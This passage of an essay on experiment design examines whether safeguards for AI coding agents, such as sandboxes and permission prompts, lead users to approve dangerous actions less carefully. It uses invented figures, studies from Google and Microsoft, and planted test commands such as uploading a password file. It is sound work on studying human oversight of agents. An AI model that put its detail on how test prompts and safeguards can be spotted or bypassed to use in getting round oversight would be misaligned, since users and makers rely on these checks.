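The slope of this curve reflects how many people switch at each point, and contains no information about how quickly anyone's trust grows.

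Psychologists have long warned that average learning curves can misrepresent how individuals learn. *Slow or sudden*, a review of learning curves in neuroscience, traces the warning to Krechevsky in the 1930s and notes that averaging across animals hides how abruptly many of them master a task. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites Estes's later point that an infinite variety of individual curves could produce the same average. Researchers still repeat the warning in work such as *Revisiting Hebb*, a review of how people memorize repeated lists. It observes that averaged results improve gradually in almost every experiment, but that individuals may not learn gradually.

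A maker could distinguish the two explanations for auto-approve without long histories by counting, for each user with about 750 sessions, how many of the last 20 used auto-approve. If people switch once, nearly every count will be close to 0 or 20. If everyone's use has grown gradually to the average of about 40%, most counts will be near 8. Counts in between are harder to interpret, because some people, like the engineer Kai, choose a mode to suit the work.

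Lining up users' histories by the date of their first auto-approved session can make users appear to have switched to auto-approve when they haven't. Someone who picks auto-approve at random for 30% of her sessions will appear to jump from 0% to 100% on that date, because the date is defined as that of her first auto-approved session. The sessions that follow are more informative, because her rate will stay near 100% if she has really switched and fall back to about 30% if she hasn't.

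Even if a user really does switch suddenly to auto-approve, their trust may have grown slowly, as in the earlier Bayesian example. But whether behavior changes suddenly or gradually matters for measuring a safeguard. If a sandbox raises the share of sessions on auto-approve by 5 percentage points, every user may be using auto-approve slightly more often, or one user in twenty may have stopped manually approving actions altogether.

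## Experiments that separate experience from exposure

A maker can avoid most of the difficulties of comparing cohorts by randomly deciding whether each user gets the safeguard when they join. Suppose it gives a sandbox to a random half of each day's newcomers. On any later date, both halves have the same mix of joining dates and the same tenure. The effects of experience, calendar date and cohort are still unknown, but each adds the same amount to both groups' averages, so subtracting one average from the other removes all three. People who joined because they had heard about the sandbox are also split evenly between the groups.

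The sandbox can still affect who stays and which prompts appear. But bounds that account for departures are easier to justify here because the groups were comparable at the start.

The result applies directly only to people who joined during the experiment. People who have worked for a year without a sandbox may react differently, and to measure their reaction the maker would have to randomize the launch date among existing users too. Colleagues also share advice and settings files, so if half a team has the sandbox, the other half may copy its habits. To avoid this, the maker should assign whole companies to one version or the other. The estimate will then be less precise, because precision depends on the number of companies as well as the number of people.

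Comparing two groups is also not enough to explain why the gap between them grows. Suppose the gap is 4 points in the first week and 13 in the ninth. Users may have gradually learned to rely on the sandbox, or a model upgrade may have changed how people react to a sandbox from the moment they get one.

### How Google measured ad blindness

Google's search team had the same difficulty with advertisements. Showing more of them may bring in more money at first, but people may then learn to ignore them, which the team calls ads blindness. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) explain why they could not measure this by tracking the gap between two randomized groups for several months. Other updates to the search engine and the time of year kept changing the immediate effect of the extra ads, often by more than the slow change they wanted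 to measure. They found it "basically impossible" to correct for this with a statistical model.

They instead changed the experiment by giving both groups the same version after months in which only one group saw the new one. Any remaining difference must then come from what people had seen before. The drawback is that no result is available until the end.

To get results sooner, they added a second experiment. Each day, they showed the new version to a new random sample of users from a large pool that otherwise saw the old version. On any given day, they could then compare people who had seen the new version continuously with people who were seeing it almost for the first time. Both groups saw the same version on the same date, so only their history differed.

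Hohnhold and colleagues plotted the results for ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, people's willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at roughly the same speed across all ten. The full paper, *Focus on the Long-Term* (2015), reports that willingness to click could rise or fall depending on the quality of the ads people had previously viewed or clicked. Google later cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years, which the team says was good for both users and the business.

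If people had simply habituated to ads, better ads should not have made them pay more attention. It looks more like they had learned to trust or distrust ads. Permission prompts may work the same way. If a sandbox removes pointless prompts, users could learn that the remaining ones are worth reading, which would work against risk compensation.

Hohnhold and colleagues identified users by cookies, which are small files in a browser, and people who keep the same cookie for months may be unusual. They doubt that this explains their results, because it is hard to see why ad quality would predict such a bias. They also checked that larger changes had larger effects. A company that makes agents can identify users by account instead. Accounts last longer than cookies, but someone with separate accounts for home and work could still end up in both groups.

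### Measuring the change in the gap

Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, propose a simpler method, which they have used at Microsoft. It needs only the usual two groups. If *T*ᵗ and *C*ᵗ are the averages in period *t* for users with and without the change, the learned effect is

(*T*ᵗ − *T*¹) − (*C*ᵗ − *C*¹).

This is how much the gap between the groups has changed since the first period. The method assumes that the passage of time affects both groups equally and that the immediate effect stays constant. When users are missing in some periods, it also assumes that they are missing in the same way in both groups, unless the analyst can sensibly count their missing values as zero.

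Sadeghi and colleagues accept that their method can mistake a seasonal change in the immediate effect for learning, but say that large errors of this kind are rare in practice. I expect them to be more common with agents, because developers keep changing both the model and the safeguards.

In one experiment, a button on the msn.com homepage opened a mail app instead of the Outlook website. Clicks on the button rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The method detected the fading effect in the total number of clicks on the page (p = 0.0083). Sadeghi and colleagues believe that people clicked in confusion until they learned what the button now did. They stopped the experiment early to spare users further annoyance.

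Their other example is less convincing. After an app update, about 300,000 users saw a special page explaining the changes, and about 300,000 others saw the regular page with a small notification. Views of the regular page were 5.1% lower in the first group over the first three days, but not significantly lower by the third week. The method's estimate of learning was significant in the first week. But the special page appeared only the first time someone opened the updated app, and every later launch was the same for both groups, so the gap would have faded even if nobody had learned anything. A sandbox that shows each new user a one-time notice could produce the same false sign of learning.

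Sadeghi and colleagues also compared the two methods in a simulation, where theirs estimated the speed of learning far more precisely, with a standard error of 0.05 compared with 2.1 for Google's. However, they split the users into 14 groups for Google's method and only two for their own, and they simulated an immediate effect without seasonal changes, which are the main weakness of their approach.

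With groups of equal size, the Microsoft method is more precise than Google's only if the correlation between a user's behavior in the two periods is above 0.5. In *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026) ran simulations in which the Microsoft method's margin of error was on average about 40% wider than Google's. They halved Google's margin by combining comparisons from many start dates and giving more weight to the more precise ones.

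Simionato and colleagues estimate learning by comparing people who entered the experiment on different dates, which they drew at random in their simulations. If people in a study of an AI agent instead enter when they join the product, those with longer exposure to the safeguard also have longer tenure, and the method will count ordinary drift as a response to the safeguard. The maker therefore has to randomize when each person gets the safeguard among people who joined at the same time.

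### Four groups of users

An agent developer can combine these ideas by randomly assigning new users to four groups. One group has the safeguard throughout, one never has it, one gets it later, and one loses it later.

In a separate invented example, the safeguard is a sandbox, and the maker switches two of the groups at the start of week 9. It measures supervision with planted test prompts that a careful user should refuse. The figures are the share that users refuse.

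| Group | Weeks 1 to 8 | Week 9 | Refused in week 1 | Refused in week 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always on | Sandbox | Sandbox | 48% | 27% |
| Never on | None | None | 52% | 40% |
| Switched on | None | Sandbox | 52% | 36% |
| Switched off | Sandbox | None | 48% | 31% |

In week 9, the never-on and switched-on groups have the same history, but only the switched-on group has the sandbox. The difference, 36 − 40 = −4 points, is the sandbox's immediate effect.

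The always-on and switched-on groups both have the sandbox in week 9, but only the always-on group has had eight weeks to get used to it. The difference between them, 27 − 36 = −9 points, is the learned effect. This is Google's comparison between continuous and new users. Comparing the switched-off and never-on groups, neither of which is using the sandbox, gives a second estimate of 31 − 40 = −9 points.

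The total effect, 27 − 40 = −13 points, is the sum of the immediate and learned effects. The never-on group's refusals also fell by 12 points between weeks 1 and 9, without any sandbox. That fall combines the effects of experience and calendar date, which don't have to be separated in this experiment.

The Microsoft formula gives the same learned effect from the first two groups alone, since (27 − 48) − (40 − 52) = −9. But if a model upgrade in week 5 had changed the immediate effect from −4 to −7 points, the always-on group would have refused 24% in week 9 and the switched-on group 33%. Comparing those two groups would still give −9, but the formula would give −12 because it would include the upgrade's 3 points in the learned effect.

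The switched-off group refused 31%, which shows that users carry their new habits into unprotected work. If they had refused 38% instead, the learned effect would be only 2 points without the sandbox, compared with 9 points with it. That would mean users had learned mainly that the sandbox protects them, and had gone back to checking once it was gone. This result would be much less worrying for someone who moves between a protected and an unprotected product. The test works only if users know that the sandbox is off, but the announcement may make them more alert for a while, so the maker should keep measuring for several weeks.

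The groups may also differ in their saved settings. People who have had a sandbox have seen fewer prompts, so they have probably written fewer allow-rules. When they lose the sandbox, they may see more prompts than the never-on group. The analyst should therefore use test prompts that no allow-rule can suppress.

The always-on group has answered fewer prompts, so its users may have habituated more slowly, and the learned effect includes this difference too. To separate it from growing confidence in the sandbox, the maker could add a fifth group whose agent runs in the sandbox but still asks about every action. Any difference between this group and the never-on group would come from the protection, and any difference between it and the always-on group would come from the number of prompts.

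With more switching dates, the maker can also estimate how fast users learn. Suppose a group that got the sandbox in week 5 refuses 6 points less in week 9 than the group that has just got it. The learned effect is −6 points after four weeks and −9 after eight. If it follows an exponential curve, as Google's did, the gap between the effect and its final value halves every four weeks, and the effect will settle at −12. Two measurements are too few to test whether the curve has that shape. Hohnhold and colleagues also found changes to the user interface much harder to model than changes to the ads. The calculation also assumes that people learn at the same speed whether they get the sandbox in week 1 or in week 5.

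### Test prompts as a fixed yardstick

A planted prompt can stay the same even when the sandbox or a model upgrade changes what the agent asks about. Anthropic used planted commands with its paid testers, and an agent's maker could do the same with ordinary users, provided the software never runs the command, even if the user approves it.

The command must produce a prompt with or without the sandbox, as uploading a file of passwords to an unknown address would. It must also suit the project, because a command to delete a database looks odd to someone editing a website. The maker could write a large set of such prompts before the experiment and draw from it at random for every group. It should keep the same set when the model changes, even if the new model would phrase its requests differently.

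A user who refuses 30% of the dangerous prompts may be refusing 30% of all prompts, without reading them carefully. The maker should therefore also plant safe prompts that look similar and compare the two refusal rates. A user who refuses 30% of the dangerous prompts and 2% of the safe ones can evidently tell them apart.

Users may learn to spot the tests, for example by noticing that the command has nothing to do with their task or by reading about the tests on a forum. Some will then refuse every test while continuing to approve real prompts unread, so they will look more careful than they are. Worse, others may approve a dangerous command because they assume it is a test. Telling people afterwards that they failed a test is fairer to them, but it may also teach them to be more careful, in which case the tests train users as well as measure them.

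The sandbox can make the tests easier to spot because it reduces the number of other prompts. If a user answers 100 prompts a week without the sandbox and another answers 25 with it, one test a week is 1% of the prompts without the sandbox and 4% with it. Planting one test per 100 prompts would make the percentages equal, but the user with the sandbox would then see only one test every four weeks.

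The safest approach is to test each user once, in a randomly chosen week, but this requires many users. In the invented example, estimating the 9-point learned effect to within 3 points takes about 1,800 tested users in each group, and estimating the 4-point immediate effect to within 1 point takes about 18,000. If the maker can't test that many, it can test most people repeatedly and keep some untested until week 9. If the untested users then refuse 40% of their first tests, while people who have already seen eight tests refuse 55%, the extra 15 points are an effect of the testing.

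The maker should tell people at sign-up that the agent occasionally shows test prompts, without saying when they will appear. This may make everyone a little more careful, which would affect how often people refuse overall more than the differences between groups. Secret tests would avoid this, but users who found out about them could stop trusting the prompts.

### Withholding a safeguard

Keeping some users on an old version for years is fairly common. According to Collis, in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, platforms such as Facebook keep a "holdout group" that gets none of the changes they are testing, to measure the combined effect over a long time. But missing a new feature seldom harms users, whereas a user without a sandbox may lose her files. Her customers, who were never asked to take part, may lose theirs too.

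In the invented example, the never-on group would approve 600 out of every 1,000 dangerous commands, and the always-on group would approve 730. If the sandbox stops 80% of the commands that users approve, 146 do harm in the always-on group, compared with all 600 in the never-on group. The sandbox therefore prevents about three-quarters of the harm, even though it makes people less careful. A maker that already knows this can't justify withholding the sandbox for long just to measure how much less careful people become.

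The switched-off group is harder to justify than the never-on group. Its members would approve 690 of the 1,000 commands, 15% more than people who never had the sandbox, because they would keep the habits they formed while it protected them. If this learned effect is real, the experiment puts them in more danger than if they had never had a sandbox. Researchers would learn little from switching the sandbox off if the effect doesn't exist.

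Google's daily reassignment is shorter but has a different drawback. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) warns that changing who is in an experiment every day can make the product worse to use. A developer whose sandbox appears on Tuesday and disappears on Wednesday may well make mistakes because of the change. For an experiment on an agent, it would be better to turn the sandbox on for a new random group each week and leave it on.

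Randomizing the order in which users get a new feature is the easiest option to justify. Makers often release features in stages anyway, as Anthropic did with auto mode, and choosing at random who waits doesn't lengthen the average wait. The maker can observe users who have never had the feature for a few weeks, then observe them after it is switched on. The maker can't learn from this what happens after six months, and should not extend the delay to find out.

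If even a short delay is unacceptable, the maker can protect everyone and randomize what people know. For example, a classifier could silently block dangerous commands for all users, with only half of them told about it. People can compensate only for a safeguard they know about, so a difference in how often the two halves refuse planted prompts would be good evidence of risk compensation. The halves will become more alike, however, as uninformed users notice blocked commands or hear about the classifier from colleagues. The reverse experiment, telling people they have protection that they lack, would be indefensible.

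The maker could also replace the group whose sandbox is switched off with one that sees prompts as if it were off, while a hidden safeguard still blocks irreversible actions. This involves some deception, so users should agree to it beforehand and get an explanation afterwards. Comparing a standard sandbox with a stricter one avoids both deceiving users and withholding the sandbox from them, but it only measures the effect of the extra strictness.

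When a safeguard is optional, the maker can invite a random subset of users to turn it on, while leaving the choice to everyone. Suppose 60% of invited users and 20% of the others adopt it, and invited users refuse test prompts at a rate 2 percentage points lower. Dividing 2 by 0.4, the difference in adoption, gives a reduction of 5 percentage points among people who adopted the safeguard because of the invitation. The calculation fails if the invitation also changes behavior in another way, such as by reminding people that agents can be dangerous.

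Any version that leaves people with less protection needs a rule, set in advance, for ending the experiment if they are harmed. Someone whose job doesn't depend on the result should apply that rule. The team at Microsoft ended an experiment because of a confusing button, and an agent's maker should be at least as ready to end one if people lose data.
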